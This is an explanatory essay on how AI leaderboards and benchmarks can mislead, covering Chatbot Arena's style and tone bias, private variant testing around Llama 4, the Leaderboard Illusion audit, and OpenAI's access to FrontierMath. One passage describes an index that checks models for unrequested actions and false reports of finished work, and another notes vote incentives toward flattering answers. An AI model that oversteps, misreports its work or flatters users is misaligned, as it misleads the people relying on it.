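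The correction can also go too far. Writing out the reasoning on a hard problem may make a model's answers both longer and more often right, and the calculation may then attribute to length some votes that were due to the reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomized trials. The formula also doesn't adjust for refusals, so a cautious model still loses votes when it declines to answer.

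Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, using a Google model to label each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same win rate as a 100-point lead. This figure does not adjust for differences in quality between the models that tend to sound cheerful and the rest. When Arena controlled for tone and style, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. These results are only indirect evidence about flattery, because Arena instructed the labeling model to ignore the user's message, so it could not distinguish praise for a bad idea from ordinary friendliness. Still, a company that trains a model to win votes has a reason to make it enthusiastic.

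The ranking also depends on who votes and what they ask. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and AI researchers. About 77% of the conversations were in English, and the average one lasted only 1.3 turns, so the early votes provide little evidence of how models handle long tasks. They also compared GPT-4 with a large Llama 2 model on small samples of prompts from different topics, using another AI model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% of the time on movie recommendations, which correspond to leads of about 590 and 20 points. If more visitors had asked about movies, the same two models would have scored closer together on the leaderboard.

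A single ranking may also hide disagreement among the voters. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active users and compared it with the overall one. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average match was 0.43 with the chess method and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people. But these users asked an average of about 59 questions each, spread over some twenty models, so each model had perhaps six battles per user. Rankings based on so few votes would differ widely even if everyone had the same taste. The large difference between the two methods on the same votes also suggests a lot of noise.

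Better evidence supports the comparisons themselves. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet the stronger model in a pair still won the same share of the decisive votes in 2024. People expected more of AI in general, but their view of which model was better did not change. A ranking built on comparisons can therefore remain useful even when satisfaction scores change.

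There is also a case for counting preferences as they are, because many requests have no correct answer. LMSYS argued in 2023 that putting chatbots in front of real users gives the most direct signal of how good they are. A company that sells a chatbot needs to know which answers customers like, and a clear layout can make an answer more useful. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation. This defense is strongest where users can judge the result themselves, as with a birthday poem. It is much weaker when a law firm gets a contract summary that leaves out a clause, because a voter would probably miss the omission too.

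### From university project to business

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, traces LMSYS, the group behind it, to a collaboration of five universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. Two of Chatbot Arena's founders, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, were graduate students at Berkeley when they started it. LMSYS became a nonprofit corporation in September 2024, and Chatbot Arena moved to its own website.

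The site's operators then turned it into a company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The University of California's investment arm was one of two lead investors in the January round.

In September 2025, between the two rounds, the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. The price depends on how many evaluations, battles, votes and prompts a customer runs through the site, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. Annualized revenue, which projects a recent period over a full year, was $30 million in January 2026. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had reached $100 million by June. The chief executive acknowledged that this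 income depends on use, not on recurring subscriptions. It would fall quickly if the laboratories tested less.

Sacra puts the site's audience at 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, twice as many as in January, and its total votes at 82 million. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round. Lightspeed had also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla in OpenAI, both of which are on the leaderboard.

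Alongside the October funding, Arena released an Alignment Index, which covers how AI systems behave when carrying out tasks for users. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index checks whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes facts or statements to the wrong source, or falsely reports that it has finished a job. In the first results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

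This is a different kind of measurement from the original vote. A user who believes a model's false report that the work is done may well prefer that model, so false reports can't be detected from preferences alone. Someone has to define what counts as an unrequested action or a finished job and then check the record, which gives Arena more discretion than it had when it only counted votes.

### Ranking one's own customers

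The companies at the top of the leaderboard are also the likely customers for paid evaluations, a conflict of interest that TechCrunch put in its headline. Arena can affect the ranking without altering any votes, because it decides which models qualify, how often each one appears, which votes to discard as suspicious and whether the default ranking corrects for style. It also lets companies test unreleased models privately, a practice that the 2025 audit criticized. Any of these choices can help one company more than another, and an organization that depends on a few large customers may hesitate to make a choice that hurts them.

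Arena replies that its public rankings are free and that customers pay only for the separate analysis. In its October announcement, Arena presented itself as the neutral third party the world needs to check how AI behaves in real use. The company also has a commercial reason to be fair, because the paid service would lose much of its appeal if people stopped trusting the public rankings.

LMArena's most concrete safeguard is the promise in its 2025 policy to release, from July 1 of that year, every vote used for the public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that anyone could recalculate the ratings. Outsiders can use those records to catch an arithmetic error or see that one model had far more battles than another, but not to tell whether Arena was right to exclude a vote or whether a customer's complaint led to a change in the rules. Free listing removes the simplest form of corruption,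 a paid place in the ranking, but Arena still depends on the companies it ranks.

A competitor could limit that dependence by giving readers a second ranking to compare with Arena's. Yupp tried to become that competitor. It opened to the public in June 2025 with $33 million in funding led by the cryptocurrency fund of a16z, a venture firm that had also backed Arena. Yupp showed people answers from different models and asked which they preferred, as Arena did, but it paid them in credits that they could spend on more AI use or exchange for money. It hoped to sell the resulting data to AI developers.

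Yupp closed in March 2026, about three months before Arena announced $100 million in annualized revenue. Paying people per vote rewards them for clicking quickly and gives them little reason to read both answers. Arena's visitors came for free access to the newest models, and its fame gave developers a reason to supply those models. More visitors meant more votes and smaller margins of error, which a new site could match only by attracting a similar crowd. Those advantages would make it hard for another rival to get started, though one failed startup doesn't prove that the market has room for only one large arena.

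## The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two models in its Llama 4 family, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. The launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena. That rating put Meta in second place, but the version people could download was a different model.

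Testers soon complained that Maverick did worse elsewhere than its rank suggested. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers in these battles were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When Arena corrected for style, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. Arena also had users vote on the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

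Arena blamed Meta. Its statement, reprinted by the software developer and AI blogger Willison (2025), said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please human voters. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically barred customized versions and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But Arena may have broken its own policy by listing the model. The policy LMSYS (2024) published for the site limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could download, reach through a programming interface or use as a service. The experimental version did not qualify if Meta offered it in none of these ways.

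Some people also accused Meta of training on test questions, which its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both men could be right, since a company can pick a different variant for each test without training any of them on the test questions.

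### The audit

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that several companies were doing a milder version of the same thing. They could test many unreleased variants of a model under code names and publish only the best. Private testing was common by then. Around its second anniversary, LMArena counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with just over 400 public models.

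The audit covers about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena's released data left out the private models, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misstate who made them. The researchers also happened to collect these battles just before Meta's launch, when its testing was probably at its peak.

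Private tests also give companies data, because a company that runs a model on its own servers sees every prompt that visitors send to it. Based on each provider's share of battles, the audit estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data, Google 19.2%, and a group of 83 open-weight models 29.7% combined. Arena showed some models far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%.

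To estimate how much such data help a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena conversations. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena had selected from its visitors' requests. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Share of Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
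|---|---|---|
| **None** | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| **30%** | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| **70%** | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, and the researchers conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. MMLU is a weak control for that, because a model could become much better at conversation without improving on multiple-choice questions. Open-ended requests from a different group of users would have been a better comparison. The experiment does show that a company with many Arena conversations can greatly improve its model's performance on similar ones. Visitors also repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those the researchers saw in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Fresh questions therefore protect Arena from contamination less than its founders hoped.

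The audit also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47 names. Retiring models can distort the ratings because the prompts keep changing. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but left early keeps a rating based mostly on English, and its old battles continue to affect the ratings of the models it played. In a simulation with four models and gradually changing tasks, the researchers got a different final ranking when they retired one model halfway through. They say the removals hurt open models most, but the difference was modest. Arena had dropped 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones.

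Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on the leaderboard. Another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also had models there. The paper discloses that the project began when the Cohere team noticed that Arena was showing the company's Aya Expanse model less often than proprietary ones. The team learned about the private variants when it asked Arena why. Cohere stood to gain from the audit's recommendations, so the audit's interpretations deserve more caution than its counts. In its reply, Arena did not dispute that Meta had tested 27 variants.

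### Arena's reply

Arena first responded publicly that it only publishes the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that this didn't address the main point, since a company that can enter dozens of models and release the one with the highest score is also choosing its score. Arena then published a longer reply that disputed six claims.

One point of dispute was the share of data going to open models. Arena said the audit put it at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The audit reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones. Together these make 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree when both kinds of model are counted.

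Arena denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories entered more because they built more. It also said that since January it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including image models, and that this was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The audit counts four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard and says Cohere entered them for the study.

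Arena also denied having an "unstated policy", noting that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules, published by LMSYS, allow a company to test an unreleased model anonymously, receive the result privately and withdraw the model. They do not mention entering several variants at once, so a small laboratory could have learned from them that private testing existed, but not that a rival was allowed to test 27 variants.

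Arena objected to the training experiment because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. The objection is fair. The audit points out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation among existing models does not guarantee that training a model for ArenaHard will raise its Arena score by as much. Arena also said that some models appeared so often because it showed the best ones more frequently to give visitors a better experience.

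The remaining two objections concern how much a company gains by testing many variants. The audit's simulation drew variants' scores at random from a bell curve centered on 1200 and recorded the highest. Arena replied that the result depends on the width of the curve, which the researchers chose without deriving it from Arena's data. The paper's figures give this complaint some support, because its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while its main text reports about 50 points from 20. The first figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

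The researchers had also tried it on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since the margins of error, about 20 points on each rating, overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't refute the audit. If noise often puts identical models 17 points apart, a company that can keep the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from it.

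### What ten tries are worth

Suppose a company enters ten identical variants of a model and each receives about 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents, enough to give its rating a standard error of about 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-rated variant will look about 15 points stronger than it is.

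Fifteen points can matter a good deal near the top of the leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model won 58% of its votes against the 20th, equivalent to a lead of about 56 points. Adjacent models were therefore about 3 points apart on average, so 15 points would be worth roughly five places. Arena also gave no tied ranks at that time, so even a small lead gave a model a higher rank.

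If the company releases the highest-rated variant and Arena keeps the old votes, the expected error falls to about 8 points after 1,200 new votes, 6 after 2,000 and 1.5 after 10,800. If Arena discards the old votes, the error disappears at once. The same calculation gives a gain of about 14 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, close to Arena's figure of 11. Arena is therefore right that the effect is limited and temporary for identical variants. But by its own account, it used to list privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. The lucky votes therefore went into the launch rating, the one companies advertise and journalists quote.

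Real variants differ in strength. Suppose their true strengths on Arena have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each rating still has a standard error of 10. The ratings will then have a standard deviation of about 22, and the highest-rated of ten variants will come out about 34 points above the company's average. About 7 of those points are luck. The other 27 or so reflect voters' actual preference for that variant, and will remain however many votes Arena collects. If a company's variants were on average 20 points weaker than a rival's only entry, its highest-rated variant would launch about 14 points ahead of the rival and later settle 7 or 8 points ahead.

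Arena sees nothing wrong with this gain, arguing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Its *FAQ* adds that AI companies test many variations in private anyway. That is reasonable if the purpose is to find the model that Arena's visitors like best. But buyers use the ranking to judge models for other work, where the variant that wins on Arena may have little advantage. Suppose that among the ten variants, strength on Arena correlates at only 0.3 with accuracy at summarizing contracts. The chosen variant is about 1.4 standard deviations better than average on Arena, but we should expect it to be only 0.4 standard deviations better at contracts. If the chattier variants make more mistakes, the correlation is negative and the company has picked a worse model for the law firm.

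The differences between the Llama 4 versions seem to have been real. If Meta's 27 variants had been identical, with 2,000 votes each, luck would have added about 16 points to the best one's score. A fall from second place to 32nd is probably too large to be explained by luck, and the emoticons and long answers show that the two versions behaved differently. The Cohere researchers ran a smaller test of the same kind with two variants of a larger model, both of which had done well in the company's internal tests. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably wasn't just luck.

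Once some companies test many variants, the others have a reason to do so too. If every company enters ten identical variants, they all gain 15 points and nobody moves up, but a company that enters only one falls behind. Visitors also end up casting most of their votes on models that nobody will release. The companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike companies choosing benchmarks for a launch, they all compete on one site, and its operator can change the rules without their agreement.

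### Which rules changed

On May 27, 2025, LMArena published a policy that contained all three promises from its reply. Every company could test several variants before release. LMArena would publish a list of retired models, starting in June. It would also mark a model's rating as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 votes from after its release, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at once.

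Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists two further changes. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, so showing a model more frequently should no longer distort the ratings. This reweighting does not show how a retired model would handle today's prompts. In September Arena replaced the provisional mark with a "preliminary" one for any model a company tested anonymously before releasing it. The new mark covers more models, but Arena now removes it after "enough" fresh votes, without specifying how many.

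Another rule, in Arena's April 30 policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), addresses the Llama 4 problem. A company can get a public rating for a model shortly before its general release if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and releases that model within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the rating until it can test the released model.

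Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts one of the audit's five recommendations in full.

| The audit's recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Publish the scores of all tested variants** | Arena gives the scores to the company privately |
| **Limit each company's private variants, for example to three at a time** | No fixed limit; companies may test several, if the site has room |
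| **Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models** | No such rule; Arena reserves the right to retire models |
| **Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest** | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| **List every retired model** | Arena keeps a public list |

A company can therefore still enter ten variants, see ten scores and publish one. Arena has also lowered the minimum number of votes for a rating from about 3,000 to 1,000, though it says most models get more. At 1,000 votes the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of ten identical variants would launch with a rating about 17 points too high. The preliminary mark is there to warn readers about this, but a company can leave the mark out when it quotes the rating in its launch announcement.

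Outsiders also have less assurance that they can check the ratings. In 2025 Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but the current policy says only that it releases "a fraction of the data". Only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model.

Arena has a commercial reason to keep the present system, because the companies that test there are also its paying customers. It could also argue that if it published every score, companies would test their variants elsewhere and visitors would lose early access to new models. The audit also recommended that companies disclose how many variants they had tested, a smaller reform that would avoid most of these problems. If Arena printed that number beside each rating, readers could at least estimate how much of a new model's lead might be luck.

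### Mathematical models of leaderboard strategy

Three papers from 2026 analyze how companies might compete on rankings. Hays and colleagues ask when a company gains by entering copies of the same model. They assume that votes exactly fit the assumptions of Arena's statistical method, so a copy can help only by luck, because the number of votes is limited. They also assume that every entry is public, that there are no ties, and that companies care about coming first, either overall or in a category such as open-weight models.

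Under those assumptions, they prove that copying a model benefits the company when the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, which gives the company another chance to win. Each copy is also a new opponent for the other models and can shift their ratings up or down, but this effect is small, at most proportional to 1/√*s*, where *s* is the number of votes per pair of models.

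Their remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict the company's order, all the models involved receive the lowest of their ratings. Suppose a company enters two identical copies, A and B, and declares A the better one. If A earns 1069 and B earns 1052, both ratings stand, but if the ratings are reversed, both models get 1052. In either case the company's top rating is whatever A earned, so entering B can't raise it. The researchers prove that under this rule a company can gain very little by doing anything except entering each distinct model once. In their simulations the rule also made the ranking more accurate, even when companies sometimes misjudged which of their models was better.

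As it stands, the method would not stop private testing, because a company that tests ten variants and withdraws nine has only one left to rank. To fix this, Arena would have to make companies name their preferred variant before they saw any votes.

A company can also climb a ranking by training on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark that combines many tests as an election, in which each test is a voter, each model is a candidate, and training on a test is like bribing that voter. The paper assumes that training on a test puts the company's model first on that test and changes nothing else, then calculates how many tests the company must train on to come first overall.

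The number of tasks a model must train on to come first depends heavily on how the benchmark combines its results. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 tasks, and the researchers had scores for 4,507 models. The typical model needs to train on 13 of the tasks to come first by average score, and on 22 to come first by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the corresponding figures are 16 and 44.5. Averaging scores lets a model that jumps from 40% to 100% on one test make up for narrow losses on many others, whereas the mean win rate ignores the size of a lead.

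The true numbers are probably lower, since training on one test is likely to help with similar ones. The paper also proves that finding the cheapest set of tests to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method solves every case quickly. This gives little practical protection, because a computer can check all 17 million combinations of 24 tasks, and a dishonest company could train on every test. But training on more tests costs more and is easier to detect, and a benchmark's organizers can switch to the mean win rate without writing new questions.

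Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, ask whether a shared ranking makes models alike. In their game, each company divides its spending among abilities such as math and coding to maximize its comparison wins minus its spending. When spending has sufficiently diminishing returns, the game has a stable outcome. Companies that are equally good at turning money into each ability can then end up with the same mix of strengths. If each has a large enough advantage in a different ability, they can specialize instead. In one example with two companies and two equally weighted abilities, each company is four times as productive in a different ability and spends everything on it. But in another, two companies with very different production methods end up with almost identical mixes because the ranking gives one ability nearly twice the weight of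 the other.

The researchers compared this theory with data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. Companies improved most in the categories where they were behind, but kept some of their strengths. Customers spread their use over more developers, and more models crowded together near the top. These are trends over time, so they cannot show that the leaderboard caused these changes. The crowding makes private testing more valuable, because a model that gains 15 points by luck will pass more of the leading models when their scores are closer together.

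## FrontierMath: a secret test paid for by a company it tested

A company can choose which public benchmarks to report, and it can tune a model to please Arena's voters. A test whose questions are kept secret by an independent organization should make both harder. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, announced such a test, called FrontierMath.

Mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems for FrontierMath. A typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The answers are often whole numbers, and a program can check all of them, so marking needs no human judgment. Epoch kept nearly all the problems unpublished. Leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems, as Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking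 scandal*.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released, and said the model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath's problems. The same day, Epoch posted a new version of its paper on the benchmark, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark."

### What OpenAI had bought

In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained about this arrangement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The mathematicians writing the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not even to email about the problems. The contractor believed that most of them expected only Epoch to run the test. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply and said that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but had not named the lab.

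Epoch then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the questions, and all the solutions except those to a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, which it requested before the November announcement but received only around the o3 launch.

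Epoch said nothing to the public because of its contract, but it also left many of the mathematicians uninformed, even though it acknowledges that it was free to tell them an AI company was sponsoring the work.

The 25% score came from OpenAI, which owned the questions, had the answers and ran the test itself. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that he believed the score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation. Montti, in Search Engine Journal, quotes Glazer's promise that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the held-out problems. But under the terms Epoch published, OpenAI would receive those questions, though not the solutions.

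OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several LessWrong readers worried more that a company with the test could run it on hundreds of small experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score. Its models would gradually come to suit the test without ever training on the questions, much as the best of many private variants suits Arena. Rivals without the problems couldn't do this. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all, but outsiders had no way to check.

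### Why Epoch's score for o3 was lower

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports that Epoch published its own results on April 18. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that Epoch's score for o3 was about 10%.

Epoch AI offers three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have put better software around the model or let it use more computing power. The choice of problems may also have mattered, since OpenAI used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version and Epoch used 290 from the February 2025 version.

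The choice of problems probably can't explain the gap by itself. At 10%, o3 solved about 29 of Epoch's 290 problems. Even if Epoch kept all 180 older problems and all 29 successes were among them, the released o3 would have scored 16% on OpenAI's set, or 22% if it had also solved the ten problems Epoch had made public.

Computing power is a more promising explanation. Epoch caps the amount of text a model can read and write while working on a problem. In November 2025 it raised the cap tenfold because models kept reaching it, so the earlier cap may have held o3 back too.

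The model had also changed. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had tested both versions on abstract puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December preview scored 76% with low computing power and 88% with high, while the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI said the released model could not use as much computing power as the preview. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of that benchmark's dataset and had not directly trained the released model on it. Still, o3's score dropped sharply on a test that OpenAI did not own and that the same outside group ran both times.

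The 25% could therefore have been an honest result. Critics can still fairly complain that for four months the public had only the higher score, from a model nobody could buy.

### Results on problems OpenAI did not have

In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, two of them public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and that Epoch held out the other 20.

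If OpenAI had trained on the 28 problems it had, its models should have done better on them than on the 20 held-out problems, but they did worse. GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 and five of the 20 over several runs. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Epoch says this difference is not statistically significant, and the held-out problems may have been easier. But if training on the answers had helped much, the held-out problems would have to be easier by an even wider margin to produce these results. The results are decent evidence that such training didn't inflate OpenAI's later scores, but they don't establish what happened with the o3 preview in 2024.

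Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking, and even that such behavior invalidates the idea of AI evaluation. They are right about the damage to those conditions in December 2024, when readers did not know to be cautious. But their claim about AI evaluation as a whole is too strong, because a held-out set can restore much of the lost trustworthiness if the tester reports its results separately from those on the other problems.

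### What Epoch changed, and how the test stands now

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry money and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. The scores now come with a note on OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) reprints it. When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and published a score of 2% on Tier 4. Eight of the 48 problems ran into technical errors, which generally counted as wrong answers. But OpenAI still has access to part of FrontierMath that its rivals lack.

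On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. A model gets no credit for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong, so neither of o3's scores was as precise as it looked.

Three months later, on September 3, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, with a score of 98%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, gives the exact figure as 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems left in the corrected version. OpenAI had received solutions to only 28 of the original 48 problems, so memorizing those could not have produced such a score.

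Forlini also noticed that OpenAI kept changing a rival's score in its launch post. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% (36 of 41 problems) to 78% (32) and then to 83% (34). On a test this small, a difference of four problems was enough to make Astra's lead look twice as large. On September 12, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, said that Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch had declared Tier 4 saturated, so the test, though secret, had stayed useful for not much longer than a year.

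*FrontierMath Erdős*, a successor by Adamczewski and Bloom, needs no secret answers. It presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The questions are public, but no answers existed for a company to train on when the test began. Five AI systems each had a budget of $300 per problem, and Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. This design works only where a program can verify an answer that no human has found, so it could not test whether a model summarizes contracts well.

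### Who can see a secret test

Tests in most subjects need an answer key, and its owner has to decide who may see it. If the questions and answers are public, anyone can rerun the test and look for mistakes, but companies can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. Secrecy makes that training harder, but outsiders can't help look for mistakes and have to trust whoever keeps the test. FutureHouse reported bad answers in Humanity's Last Exam within six months of the exam's release, whereas FrontierMath's major correction came about nineteen months after its release.

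In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions, answers and scoring thresholds secret while publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, works roughly like this. FrontierMath partly did too, since Epoch published sample problems, its instructions to the models and its scoring rules. But a test can be more secret from some people than from others, as the terms for FrontierMath's first version show.

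| Who | Questions | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch** | All | All |
| **OpenAI, first 300 problems** | All | All but the 50 held out |
| **OpenAI, 48 private Tier 4 problems** | 28 by agreement | The same 28 |
| **Another company with a closed model** | Those Epoch sends to its servers | None |
| **The public** | 12 samples | The same 12 |

As on Arena, a company that runs its own model receives and can store every question sent to the model. Epoch could keep 20 Tier 4 problems out of the agreement, but it still had to send them to OpenAI's servers to test OpenAI's models.

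When Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2, it avoided the problem by running the model on servers belonging to another company, Fireworks, which it could do because DeepSeek lets anyone download the model. For a closed model, the tester has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions, unless the developer agrees to hand over the model or run it somewhere neutral.

A company that stores the questions still lacks the answers, which gives some protection, but it could hire mathematicians to work them out. Epoch's job advertisement offered $300 to $1,000 for each new problem, so even at several times that price, solutions to 300 problems would cost a frontier laboratory very little. Once its own models can solve most of the problems, it may not need the mathematicians.

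### A simulation of public and secret tests

Nobody has given the same companies public tests in one market and secret ones in another, which would settle how much secrecy helps. Dave and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, simulated this experiment in October 2026, with language models playing the companies, funders and regulator. The six companies compete over 40 monthly rounds. Each has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus noise.

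Fixed rules determine how 51 groups of customers behave. Each group's satisfaction depends on a company's true abilities, weighted by what that group needs. The researchers measure the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matches best.

They ran the market ten times with all 13 benchmarks public and ten times with all of them secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks but widened it in every run on the other three, which test instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When they replaced the language models with simple rules, the gap moved in the same direction as before on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

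The gap could widen because the researchers assumed that a secret test weights abilities slightly differently from its public version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public medical test is weighted 65% to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, and that a model scores 50 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning. The model gets 60.5 overall on the public test, but 65 on a secret version that weights the two equally. It is no more useful to patients and doctors, so the gap grows by 4.5 points. In the simulation, companies had become strong in reasoning because most of the benchmarks rewarded it, and the secret medical test gave them undeserved credit for it.

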